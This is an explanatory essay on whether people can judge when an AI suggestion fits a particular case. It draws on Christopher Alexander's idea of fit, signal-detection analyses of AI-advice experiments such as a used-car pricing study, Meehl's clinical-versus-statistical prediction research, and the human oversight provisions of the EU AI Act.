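# Can people tell when an AI suggestion fits the problem at hand, and can that judgement be built into machines?

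## What does it mean for a suggestion to fit a problem?

A suggestion *fits* a problem when acting on it would serve the purpose in this particular case, given all its circumstances. In medicine, education, business and other fields, AI systems now receive a description of a case and return a suggestion, such as a diagnosis, a price, a route or a block of code, which a person then acts on or rejects. Experiments on this step, in the field called human-AI decision-making, usually score each suggestion as right or wrong. Suggestions at work are harder to classify this way, because advice that is good for most cases of a kind can be bad for the one at hand. How well people recognise fit is a separate question from whether that recognition can be built into a machine.

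### Three senses of a good suggestion

In a hypothetical case, a woman sees her family doctor about a bladder infection. The practice's software reads her record and proposes trimethoprim, the antibiotic that the local guideline lists as the first choice. The record shows no allergy, healthy kidneys and no other medicines. But a hospital clinic has also prescribed her methotrexate for arthritis, and that prescription never reached the practice's record. Together the two drugs can stop the bone marrow from making enough blood cells, which can be fatal.

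The suggestion is valid in general, since trimethoprim is a reasonable treatment for infections of this sort. It also meets the stated requirements, because the dose is within range and the software found no conflict with the record. But it does not serve the purpose, which was to cure this woman without harming her. The software did not malfunction, and an auditor working from the same record would have passed the prescription. The problem is a piece of *private information*, a fact about the case that a person has but the system's input lacks. Here the patient has it, and the doctor can get it only by asking her.

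The three answers can also differ in the opposite direction. If the practice requires doctors to prescribe the guideline's first choice, a second-choice antibiotic that is safe with methotrexate would break the rule but fit the patient. This matters when reading the research because experimenters normally score advice as "correct" by comparing it with a stored answer. This comparison measures fit only if whoever wrote the stored answer considered everything that mattered in the case.

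### Alexander on fit and misfit

The architect Christopher Alexander gave a useful account of the third sense in *Notes on the Synthesis of Form* (1964). He described every design problem as an effort to fit two things, a *form* and its *context*, to each other. The form is the part of the world that the designer controls, such as a kettle. The context is whatever makes demands on the form, which for a kettle includes the hand that lifts it, the stove, and the factory that has to produce it. If we apply this to advice, the prescription is the form, and the patient with both her illnesses is the context. Alexander added that the boundary between form and context can move. A designer who decides that a kettle is the wrong way to heat water may end up redesigning the house, and a doctor may likewise move from asking which antibiotic to give to asking whether the patient needs one.

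In Alexander's view, fit is the absence of misfits, so people recognise it by looking for misfits and finding none. His simplest case is an engineer who wants to make a metal face level. The engineer inks a standard steel block that is already level, rubs the metal face against it, and grinds away the high spots where ink appears, repeating this until no ink shows. The ink only marks where the face is not yet level. Matching a button from a box of assorted buttons works the same way. One rejects this button as too large and that one as too dark, and keeps the first in which one can find nothing wrong. Similarly, people who could not say what makes a house suit its occupants can say at once that the kitchen is hard to clean or that the grill spits fat in their eyes.

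Alexander thought that nobody could write down all the misfits and check for each, because the list would be "potentially endless". Besides the button's size, colour and number of holes, it would have to give its specific gravity and electrostatic charge, and state that it must not be made of paper. People cope because they name only the differences likely to cause trouble, and because most strange objects never turn up. No button in the box carries a charge of a thousand coulombs, so nobody needs a rule against it. For real design problems, the best anyone can do is gather the errors seen in past solutions and imagine a few more. Essence of Software's *What is a design problem?*, which applies Alexander's book to software, gives a modern example. The ring/silent switch on the iPhone X trapped some users' hair and pulled it out when they moved the phone away from their heads. It is hard to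 imagine a requirements document that would have ruled this out.

Alexander allowed two fully adequate tests of fit. One is to put the form into its context and see what happens, which for the prescription means giving the woman the drug. The other is to check the form against a complete description of what the context demands, which nobody has for most real contexts. Whatever people use instead is a finite list of misfits that somebody thought of, whether it is a treatment guideline, a contract, or the unit tests and scoring rubrics that machines use to check other machines' work. A suggestion that passes has none of the listed faults, as far as the description of the case reveals them. It can still fail because the list lacks an item, as happened with the phone. It can also fail because the description lacks a fact, as happened with the prescription, even though interaction checkers do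 look for methotrexate. A longer list would fix only the first kind of failure.

The argument is too strong in places. Some problems do have complete specifications, as Alexander himself said. An engineer can define levelness as a limit on how much the surface may vary, then measure the metal face without using the standard block. Someone can check the proposed prime factors of a large number by multiplying them together and confirming that each is prime, and no hidden circumstance can change the result. Alexander replied that such cases are not really design problems, because a full description of the context already describes the form. That makes his claim partly true by definition. One has to examine a task at work to find out whether it resembles the metal face or the house, and many tasks resemble both. For example, it is easy to measure a kettle's capacity against a standard, but not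 the comfort of its handle.

An endless list of possible misfits can still work in practice if unlisted ones rarely turn up. Alexander gave no figures on how often they do, but his button example suggests that a short list works well when the buttons are ordinary. If an AI system makes errors that no human colleague would make, experience with colleagues' suggestions may be a poor guide to the misfits in its suggestions.

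Philip Steadman, of University College London, has raised two further objections. The first is that "fit" can mean touching at all points, as a shoe fits a foot, or appropriateness in a much wider sense. The metal face illustrates the narrow meaning, and Steadman thinks it makes the wide one seem more objective than it is. He also found the method paradoxical, because a designer cannot imagine how a form will fail before having some idea of the form. This second objection is a serious problem for Alexander's procedure, which began with a list of misfits and only later arrived at a shape. It is much less of a problem when his idea is used to judge suggestions, because the person judging already has the form in front of them.

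Alexander later rejected "design methods" as a subject of study, in his 1971 preface, and called his mathematical way of breaking a problem into parts unnecessary. Gabriel (2023), in *Notes on “Notes on the Synthesis of Form”*, tried to replicate the book's computed example and failed. But Alexander did not dispute his account of fit in the preface, and that account does not depend on the mathematics.

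Alexander also held that a group of people can learn to agree about which kettles are comfortable to hold, even though no known measurement tracks that comfort. People can therefore judge consistently what nobody can measure, which matters for machines. He described apprentices in traditional crafts who learn in much the same way, by imitating others and having their mistakes corrected, without ever hearing a rule. What they acquire is usually called *tacit knowledge*, which shows in what a person does but which the person cannot fully state. The idea is most closely associated with the philosopher Michael Polanyi.

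### What people do with advice

*Reliance* means acting on a system's advice, whatever one feels about the system. It differs from trust, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may have a low opinion of a system and still have to rely on it. *Overriding* a system means deciding against its advice.

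Reliance is *appropriate* when a person follows right advice and overrides wrong advice. *Over-reliance* is following wrong advice, and *under-reliance* is rejecting right advice. Researchers differ on what counts as over-reliance. On the broad definition, it includes a participant who gives a wrong answer, sees the system give the same wrong answer, and sticks with it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition, which counts only participants who start with the right answer and abandon it for wrong advice. This isolates the harm done by the advice, because it excludes errors that people would have made alone. Both definitions need a right answer to score against, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes that there may not be one for personal or moral advice.

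*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, and *algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a system's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. These tendencies differ from over-reliance and under-reliance, which are outcomes and can have other causes. The doctor in the invented case might compare the proposed prescription with the record line by line, find nothing wrong, and sign. She has over-relied, since the advice was wrong for this patient, but she did check, so it would be unfair to accuse her of automation bias. The EU's AI Act does not keep the tendency and the outcome separate. Its provision on human oversight, published by the European Commission as *Article 14*, uses "automation bias" for a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, and calls for the people who oversee high-risk systems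 to remain aware of it. That awareness might lead the doctor to read the record twice, but she would still miss the problem because the methotrexate isn't in the record.

### Who has the last word

How much a person's judgement of fit can achieve depends on their role in the decision. With a human in the loop, the system advises and a person decides, so if the software proposes trimethoprim, no prescription exists until the doctor signs. With a human over (or on) the loop, the system decides and a person may intervene, so the prescription goes to the pharmacy at noon unless the doctor stops it. With a human out of the loop, the system decides alone. These are the usual terms, and PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, a guide for companies from Singapore's data protection regulator, uses them. One of its examples of a human out of the loop is Grab, a ride-hailing company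 whose software makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute, far too many for anyone to review. Its example of a human over the loop, a satellite navigator, is a poor choice because the driver picks the route. No decision takes effect without a human act, which is the framework's own test for a human in the loop.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) draws the line more sharply, by what causes the decision. A person is on the loop if the process would produce its decision anyway and the person can only prevent, change or override it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts the same scheme and explains that a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without them. The practical difference shows when the person does nothing. If the doctor is called away before noon, the in-the-loop arrangement leaves the patient without an antibiotic for a few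 hours, while the on-the-loop arrangement sends her a dangerous one.

The labels are less reliable than the definitions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person is there to prevent harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an action; and to machine learning, where the person's responses become training material. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises organisations for advertising a human in the loop without saying what the human does, and blames this in part on regulation that exempted systems in which a person played some role. The boundary between advising and deciding is also open to dispute. In the *SCHUFA* case, which *Constitutive vs. Corrective* discusses, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, so a score that looks like advice may legally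 count as a decision.

### Why the two questions are separate

Even if machines cannot judge whether a suggestion fits a problem, it does not follow that a person should have the last word. People may judge fit badly too, in which case requiring human approval adds only delay and someone to blame. It is also possible that people are good judges and that a machine could learn to match them, from examples if not from rules. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse a high-risk system's output, and to halt the system with a stop button, but the law cannot give them the ability to judge when to do so.

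In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants did worse by choosing which AI suggestions to follow than they would have done by accepting them all. The AI's advice was right on 75% of trials, so accepting every suggestion would have been appropriate on 75% of them. Participants acted appropriately on between 61.8% and 66.9%, depending on which of four interfaces they had. They overrode the advice on 30.5% of all trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. The published shares imply that they overrode roughly 39% of the wrong suggestions and 28% of the right ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but not enough to make up for the correct advice they rejected.

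The best of those interfaces broke the advice down by type of input and added explanations. Participants who used it followed correct advice more often than those who saw only the overall recommendation (77.4% against 67.8%), but they also caught fewer of the system's errors (35.4% against 43.8%). They were more willing to follow advice but no better at telling good advice from bad. If the system had been wrong more often than right, this greater willingness would have lowered their score.

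## How can one measure whether people judge fit well?

In an experiment with AI advice, a person's score can rise just because they agree more often with a system that is usually right, even if they are no better at judging fit. Researchers can separate better judgement from readier agreement by counting how often people accept and reject right and wrong suggestions, then applying signal detection theory to the counts. But they first need to know which suggestions were right, which is a harder problem because there is often no such record for fit.

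### Four outcomes and two rates

Advice is either right or wrong, and a person either follows it or overrides it, which gives four outcomes. The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* counted all four. Its 240 participants had bought or evaluated used cars, but none was a professional dealer or appraiser. Each saw 16 listings from the German website mobile.de, with photographs, technical details and an asking price, and decided whether the price was reasonable or too high. The advice came from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The researchers picked the listings so that the advice was right for 12 of each participant's cars and wrong for the other four, and they gave no feedback during the task.

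The simplest of the four displays showed only the system's overall verdict. The most detailed also showed a verdict based on the photographs alone and another based on the technical details alone, with a short explanation for each of the three verdicts.

| Share of all decisions | Plainest display | Richest display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, followed | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Right advice, overridden | 24.2% | 17.0% |
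| Wrong advice, followed | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Wrong advice, overridden | 10.9% | 8.9% |

Dividing by how often the advice was right or wrong gives the two conditional rates already quoted for this experiment. With the plainest display, participants followed 67.8% of the right advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With the richest display, they followed 77.4% of the right advice and overrode 35.4% of the wrong advice.

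The share of right advice a person follows and the share of wrong advice they override need to be read together. Someone who accepts every suggestion gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, while someone who tosses a coin gets 50% on each, on average. Both totals are 100%, even though neither person has looked at a car. A total above 100% is therefore a rough sign that a person can tell right advice from wrong. The total was 111.6% with the plainest display and 112.8% with the richest, so participants had a little of this ability, and about the same amount with either display.

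The measures researchers report most often would not show this. Raees and Papangelis found that 16 of their 22 papers reported the accuracy of final decisions, which rose here from 61.8% to 66.9%. Another common measure, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the agreement fraction, is the share of decisions that match the system's. It rose from 64.9% to 74.1%. From those two figures alone, a reader could not tell whether the richer display had improved people's judgement or made them more compliant.

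### Discrimination and readiness to follow

Signal detection theory gives a more exact way to separate the two. It assumes that each suggestion gives the person some impression of how well it fits. Right suggestions make a better impression on average, but some wrong ones look better than some right ones, so the impressions form two overlapping bell curves. *Discrimination*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the person cannot tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

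The person also needs a cut-off, and follows any suggestion whose impression is above it. This cut-off is the *criterion*, written c and measured from the midpoint between the two curves. A negative c means the person is generally ready to follow advice, and a positive c means they are generally reluctant.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, calculate both numbers from the share of right advice that people follow (H) and the share of wrong advice that they follow (F):

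d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

In the used-car experiment, participants who saw the plainest display followed 67.8% of the right advice (H). They overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice, so they followed the other 56.2% (F). These rates give d′ = 0.462 − 0.156, or about 0.31, and a criterion of −0.31. For the richest display, H is 77.4% and F is 64.6%, so d′ = 0.752 − 0.374, or about 0.38, and the criterion is −0.56. Both values of d′ are low. A person with a d′ of 1 who followed half of the wrong advice would follow 84% of the right advice.

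The criterion changed considerably between the two displays, while d′ rose only from 0.31 to 0.38. If only the criterion had changed, participants' accuracy would have risen from 61.8% to about 65.7%. Roughly four of the five percentage points they gained therefore came from agreeing more often. The remaining percentage point depends on the difference in d′, which may well be chance. Each display produced only 240 decisions about wrong advice, and if those decisions were independent, the difference is about half its standard error. The study's own tests lead to the same conclusion, since neither the extra verdicts nor the explanations had a detectably different effect on right and wrong advice.

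The experiment also found that showing participants both the verdict from the photographs and the verdict from the technical details moved the criterion when the two matched. Participants then followed right advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the verdicts clashed, showing them changed almost nothing. The researchers had fixed the system's accuracy at 75% whether the verdicts matched or clashed, so a match was no evidence that the advice was right. Participants seem to have taken it as confirmation anyway, although both verdicts came from the same model and could share the same mistake.

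The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, and a single pair of rates is not enough to test that. But the raw rates show much the same pattern. People followed right advice 9.6 percentage points more often with the richest display than with the plainest, and wrong advice 8.4 points more often.

### What people would have decided alone

Participants in the used-car experiment saw the advice together with the listing, so nobody knows what they would have decided without it. Their d′ therefore does not show that the advice influenced anybody. Someone who ignored the advice and judged 56% of the cars correctly, making mistakes unrelated to the system's, would also have a d′ of about 0.31. In a way that score would be fair, because in a task with two options, anyone who can judge the car can judge the advice.

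To find out what the advice changed, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people to decide twice, once before they see it and once after. They then ignore every case in which the first answer already matched the advice, since agreement looks the same whether or not the person relied on anything. Two measures describe the cases that remain:

- *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share of these in which the person switches to the advice.
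- *Relative self-reliance* covers the cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person keeps their own answer.

In their experiment, people read hotel reviews and judged whether each was genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. In the group that received advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. This means that people switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 0.04. Schemmer and colleagues took the self-reliance figure to mean that people could recognise wrong advice "to a high degree". This is hard to accept, because people also kept their first answer about 70% of the time when the advice was right.

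Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfake videos. When people and the system disagreed, people adopted right advice in 34% of cases and rejected wrong advice in 80%. Those rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a criterion of about 0.63. The used-car experiment found a negative criterion, but its figures include all the easy cases in which person and system already agreed, whereas Berger and colleagues counted only disagreements. The d′ and criterion values from the two designs are therefore not comparable.

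Studies that ask people to decide twice, first without advice and then with it, differ from software at work, which usually shows its suggestion at once. Committing to a first answer may also make people defend it more stubbornly. Twenty of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this design. Some of the datasets in *Beyond AI advice* avoid these problems by giving advice to one group and none to another. Berger and colleagues used the group without advice to estimate how many people would have disagreed with it, and the difference between the groups to estimate how many people it had persuaded. This method gives estimates for a group, but it cannot show whether any particular person changed their mind.

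Papers are also hard to compare because they use different names for the same outcome. Raees and Papangelis list three naming schemes. When a person starts with a wrong answer and adopts correct advice, this counts as "appropriate reliance" in one scheme, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third.

### When an override pays

A person who sees something odd about a suggestion has to decide whether it is odd enough to reject. That threshold depends on how often the system is right, and one can calculate it exactly for a task with two options in which both kinds of error are equally bad.

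Let *a* be the system's accuracy. Before the person notices anything, the odds that the advice is wrong are (1 − a) to a. At 75% accuracy that is 25 to 75, or one to three. Now the person notices a sign of misfit, such as rust in a photograph of a car that the system considers fairly priced. The sign multiplies those odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how often the sign appears when advice is wrong divided by how often it appears when advice is right. With two options, the person's alternative is right exactly when the advice is wrong, so overriding pays once the advice is more likely wrong than right. This happens when

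likelihood ratio > a / (1 − a)

At 75% accuracy, the sign has to be more than three times as common with wrong suggestions as with right ones. Suppose it appears with 60% of wrong suggestions and 20% of right ones. Out of 100 suggestions, 15 of the 25 wrong ones and 15 of the 75 right ones would show the sign. Overriding all 30 would correct 15 errors and create 15 new ones, for no net gain. The ratio has to exceed 19 at 95% accuracy and 99 at 99% accuracy. Even a sign that appeared with every error of a 99% accurate system would be too weak if it also appeared with 2% of the right suggestions.

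Participants in the used-car experiment were far below their threshold. Across all four displays, they overrode about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, a ratio of about 1.4 when they needed more than 3. They corrected the system on 9.7% of all trials and introduced an error on 20.8%, so their overrides lowered their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points compared with accepting everything. The ratio is an average, so some participants may have had excellent reasons for some of their overrides.

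Even a contrary first opinion may be too weak a sign that advice is wrong. The pooled figures from Berger and colleagues imply that people's unaided answers differed from about 57% of the wrong advice and 27% of the right advice, a ratio of about 2. Because the systems were right 77% of the time, that ratio would have had to exceed about 3.3 for the advice to be more likely wrong than right when the answers differed. This is only a rough guide because the systems' accuracy varied a lot between datasets, but it suggests that having a different first answer was not a good enough reason for the average participant to override the advice.

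The same model gives the best accuracy that a person can reach with a given d′, if they set their criterion perfectly:

| System's accuracy | Likelihood ratio needed | Best accuracy with d′ = 1 | Best accuracy with d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 77.7% | 87.3% |
| 95% | 19 | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| 99% | 99 | 99.0% | 99.0% |

A person with a d′ of 2 is very useful alongside a system that is right 75% of the time, but adds almost nothing to one that is right 99% of the time. With a d′ of 0.3 or 0.4, as in the used-car experiment, the best policy is to accept practically every suggestion, even from the system that is right 75% of the time.

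This creates a problem for the usual definition of appropriate reliance. A participant who cannot tell right advice from wrong does best by accepting all of it, yet the usual definition would count a quarter of those decisions as over-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the definition lacks a statistical foundation and can lead to contradictions. It proposes separating two losses, one from following advice too much or too little and one from failing to tell cases apart. We can roughly separate them for the plainest used-car display. Participants scored 61.8% but could have scored about 75% without getting any better at telling right advice from wrong, so they lost about 13 points by overriding the advice too readily. They could have gained the remaining 25 points only by getting better at telling right advice from wrong.

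The accuracy in the formula should be the system's accuracy on cases like the one at hand. If a system is right about 95% of all prescriptions but only 60% of those for patients who also attend a hospital clinic, the threshold for those patients is 1.5, not 19. Some signs are strong enough to exceed both thresholds. Very few patients for whom trimethoprim is safe will mention that they take methotrexate, so a doctor who hears this has good reason to override the software, however accurate it is overall.

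The threshold changes, often by a lot, when the two kinds of error do unequal harm. The new threshold is the old one multiplied by the harm of wrongly overriding the system and divided by the harm of wrongly following it. If following wrong advice does 33 times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the threshold for a 99% accurate system falls from 99 to 3. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) also treats the criterion as a threshold likelihood ratio whose best value depends on the payoffs. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adds that a person working with a system should vary the criterion, requiring less evidence for an answer the system supports than for one it opposes.

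Accuracy is not a fair score when one kind of error does more harm than the other. The used-car participants made about 2.1 harmful overrides for each helpful one, so their overrides would have been worthwhile overall only if following wrong advice had done more than about 2.1 times as much harm as overriding right advice. In that experiment, neither error affected participants' pay, which was fixed at £2.50. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct answer, so both errors lost participants the same amount.

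Most work also offers more than two options, which raises the threshold for overriding. A doctor who rightly rejects a diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one. If her replacement is right only half the time, the sign has to be twice as strong before overriding improves her chance of a correct diagnosis. When she can ask a question or order a test before deciding, the threshold for doing so depends on how much time and money the check takes, and can be much lower than the threshold for overriding.

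### Scoring fit without an answer key

All of these measures require someone to sort the advice into right and wrong first. In the used-car experiment, three automotive experts decided which prices were reasonable, without seeing the system's advice. Their verdicts let the experiment score correctness (whether a price was in line with the market) but not fit (whether the car suited a particular buyer, such as one with three children and a narrow garage).

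For decisions at work, the first obstacle is that nobody sees the outcome of the option not taken. If a doctor rejects the antibiotic her software suggests and the patient recovers on another, she never learns whether the first would have worked as well. Some of the best answer keys in research have the same gap. One skin-cancer dataset in *Beyond AI advice* contains only moles whose diagnosis was confirmed by biopsy, so it leaves out any mole that no doctor thought worth removing. In another dataset, participants predicted whether people sentenced in Pennsylvania would be rearrested within three years of release. That record covers only people the state released, and it counts arrests rather than crimes. A trial that randomly assigns cases to follow the advice or not can show which policy works better on average, but not in which cases the advice was wrong.

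Researchers who have no outcome to score against often use a panel of experts instead, as in the used-car experiment and in a trial in Kenyan clinics that a later section describes. Experts disagree, however, and *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* does not report how often its three experts disagreed. Even a small error rate in the answer key can distort the score, because most of the errors fall in the small group of cases that the key marks as wrong advice. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, the key errs at random on 5% of cases, and a person judges perfectly. Out of 10,000 suggestions, 500 are wrong, and the key correctly marks 475 of them. It also marks 475 of the 9,500 right suggestions as wrong. Half of the advice marked wrong is therefore good, and the person, who correctly follows it, appears to miss half of the system's errors. As systems improve, the key has to improve faster,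 or the score will mostly reflect the key's mistakes.

Finally, some decisions have no agreed right answer. Two people with the same facts and the same offer of a job abroad may reasonably choose differently, and either may see it differently a year later. One can still ask whether a choice served the aims the person stated beforehand, or whether others in the same position would have chosen the same, but these are weaker standards than a biopsy. Experimenters mostly avoid such cases. Two of the datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, on reviews of books and beers, contain only reviews that people in a pilot study had found unambiguous. This makes the scores cleaner but removes the cases in which fit is hardest to judge.

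When datasets do include doubtful cases, the scoring usually forces them into one of two categories. In the deepfake dataset, participants marked their confidence on a slider, and Berger and colleagues randomly assigned answers at the exact midpoint to "fake" or "genuine". In another dataset, ChatGPT 3.5 checked political headlines and answered "unsure" for about 65% of the true ones. Berger and colleagues, like the original researchers, counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, which put the model's accuracy at 52%. Under that rule, a reader who believed a true headline after the model answered "unsure" counts as having overridden wrong advice, even though the model had given no verdict.

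## What is the case for leaving the decision with a person?

Participants in the used-car experiment would have done better to accept every suggestion, so human review does not always improve decisions. People who want a person to make the final decision usually give four reasons. A person may know facts that the model lacks, may notice that conditions have changed since its makers built it, and may weigh aims that nobody gave it. Someone must also be accountable for the decision. The first three are reasons to expect better decisions, so evidence can count against them. The fourth could still hold even if human review made decisions no more accurate.

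### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of a fact outside the model in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula with a good record gives a 90% chance that a certain man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg and has it in a cast. Anyone who knew this would lower the estimate.

The formula is sound, but broken legs are rare. The people whose habits were used to build it probably included nobody in a cast, so its makers could not estimate how much a cast matters. The observer has no statistics on casts either, but knows that people in casts have trouble getting about, which going to the cinema requires. Adding a "broken leg" variable would fix the formula for this man but not for the next one, who has been arrested or whose wife is in labour. Alexander saw the same difficulty in listing every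 misfit. A doctor who hears about the methotrexate is in the observer's position.

When a prediction is 90% accurate, the threshold for overriding it is a likelihood ratio of nine. The broken leg easily passes that threshold. If a fresh cast is 100 times as common among men who stay at home as among men who go out, the chance that this man goes out falls from 90% to about 8%.

Meehl also warned that people see broken legs too often. A cast is easy to see, and its effect on a trip to the cinema is clear. An observer who feels that a patient is unusually motivated, or that an applicant is hiding something, can be sure of neither the fact nor its effect. Suppose a formula makes 200 predictions and gets 90% of them right, and one of its errors is about a man with a broken leg. An observer who spots the leg corrects that error. If the same observer also overrides ten other predictions because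 of exceptions that do not exist, about nine of those overrides replace a right prediction with a wrong one, and about one corrects an error by chance. The observer ends up with about seven more errors than the formula made alone.

*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, reported that this is roughly what happened in the few studies that gave clinicians a formula's conclusion and let them depart from it. The clinicians made more bad departures than good ones and would have been more accurate if they had always followed the formula. They may still have had useful knowledge of their own, which separate statistical tests can check for, but any such knowledge did not make up for the bad departures.

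### Formulas against judges

The main objection to relying on a person's extra knowledge comes from a long series of studies comparing people with formulas. They compare clinical prediction, in which a person combines the information about a case in their head, with statistical or mechanical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines it. Meehl's book reviewed about 20 comparisons, most of them between clinical psychologists and simple statistical models, on outcomes such as success in studies or a return to crime. The models used only part of the information that the clinicians had, and the clinicians could have spotted broken legs. The models still made better forecasts in almost every case, according to Kahneman and Klein in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009).

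In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. Kahneman and Klein give the count as 63 studies favouring the formula, eight favouring clinicians and 65 showing no real difference. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview, although one might expect an interview to help them notice what a formula misses. In a 1996 summary of the same research, Grove and Meehl attributed the eight exceptions to chance and to clinicians having had more information than the formula. If they were right about the information, extra facts can make a person more accurate than the formula, but they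 did so in only a small share of studies.

Even very crude formulas can predict better than experts. Dawes showed this in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), where "improper" means that nobody had fitted the weights to past outcomes. In one of his examples, an admissions committee at the University of Oregon had rated applicants for graduate study, and teachers later rated the students who came. The committee's ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with the teachers' ratings. An equally weighted total of three facts about each student (undergraduate grades, a test score and how selective their college was) had a correlation of 0.48. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committee, because the teachers rated only students it had admitted, which left out many applicants it thought weak. But Dawes found the same pattern in other datasets. He concluded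 that experts are good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them.

These results apply only indirectly to a person who reviews AI advice. Most of the studies compared a person with a formula, and few tested what happens when the person sees the formula's answer first. They also measured average accuracy over ordinary cases, so a person could be less accurate on average and still catch a rare disaster that the formula would miss. This is a reason to leave the decision with a person only if that person accepts the formula's answer in ordinary cases.

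Kahneman and Klein's explanation of the record allows for cases like the broken leg. They argue that people lose to formulas mainly where every available cue is weak. Formulas are better at detecting weak cues and weight them the same way each time, whereas a person who sees the same case twice often reaches two different conclusions. They found no study in which clinicians had missed a highly reliable cue that the formula used, since people normally learn such cues with enough practice and quick feedback. Formulas also win where cues are so reliable that almost every case is easy, because people's attention occasionally lapses. Someone who reviews an accurate system all day is likely to have the same lapses.

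### When is a reviewer's intuition worth trusting?

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Gary Klein studied experts such as fire commanders, whose intuition often works. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Their joint paper sets two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The surroundings must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building gives signs before it collapses, but there are almost no cues to a share's future price because the current price already reflects what the public knows. Experience therefore doesn't help people predict share prices.

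A doctor who reviews a system's prescriptions has to meet these conditions both for medicine and for the system's mistakes. She may know infections very well and still be unable to tell when the software is wrong. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule among professionals. Auditors, for example, may be expert in accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

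The system's mistakes may follow a pattern that could help the doctor decide when to overrule it. For example, it might often fail with patients who also attend a hospital clinic. But the more accurate the system is, the fewer mistakes she has to learn from. If she reviews 20 prescriptions a day from software that is right 99% of the time, she meets about one wrong suggestion a week, or 50 a year. If she finds out how things turned out in only one case in ten, she will hear of about five of those 50. A new version of the software may then make different mistakes.

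People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A loan officer who turns down applicants that the software approved could face a milder version of this problem. She never finds out whether they would have repaid a loan from her bank, so she can go on thinking that she was right about them all.

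A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether she is right, since a wrong hunch feels much like a right one. However, Kahneman and Klein say that real experts can often recognise when a case is unlike those they know. This difference is useful when deciding what to ask of a reviewer. An experienced doctor may be good at noticing that a patient is unusual, and it would make sense for that to lead to a question or a test. Her certainty that the software is wrong is a less reliable guide, because people are bad at knowing where their certainty comes from.

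### When conditions change

Using a formula assumes that the future will resemble the cases it was built from. Kahneman and Klein agree that any algorithm that replaces human judgement needs people to supervise it, partly for this reason. Some changes are obvious to anyone who follows the news. A person pricing houses will hear that the town's main employer is closing, and may hear it months before sale prices reflect it. The closure is a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the formula lacks, and it affects the whole town.

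Gradual change is much harder for one person to see. Suppose a system's accuracy falls from 95% to 90%. A doctor who learns the outcome of 20 cases would expect two errors instead of one, but even before the fall she had about a one-in-four chance of seeing two or more. A hospital that pools 2,000 outcomes would expect about 200 errors instead of about 100, a rise far too large to be chance. So someone should certainly watch for change, but for slow change it should be someone with the pooled figures, who does not need to approve each prescription. Kahneman and Klein add that people tend to become more passive and less watchful once an algorithm is in charge, so a reviewer may miss even the changes that are easy to see.

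### Aims the model was not given

The comparisons between clinicians and formulas all concern predictions, and a decision usually needs more than a prediction. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may have a risk score that estimates the chance of a new arrest. The judge also has to consider the defendant's liberty, the job the defendant may lose after a month in jail, and the presumption of innocence. Even a perfectly accurate score would not settle how much risk justifies jailing someone.

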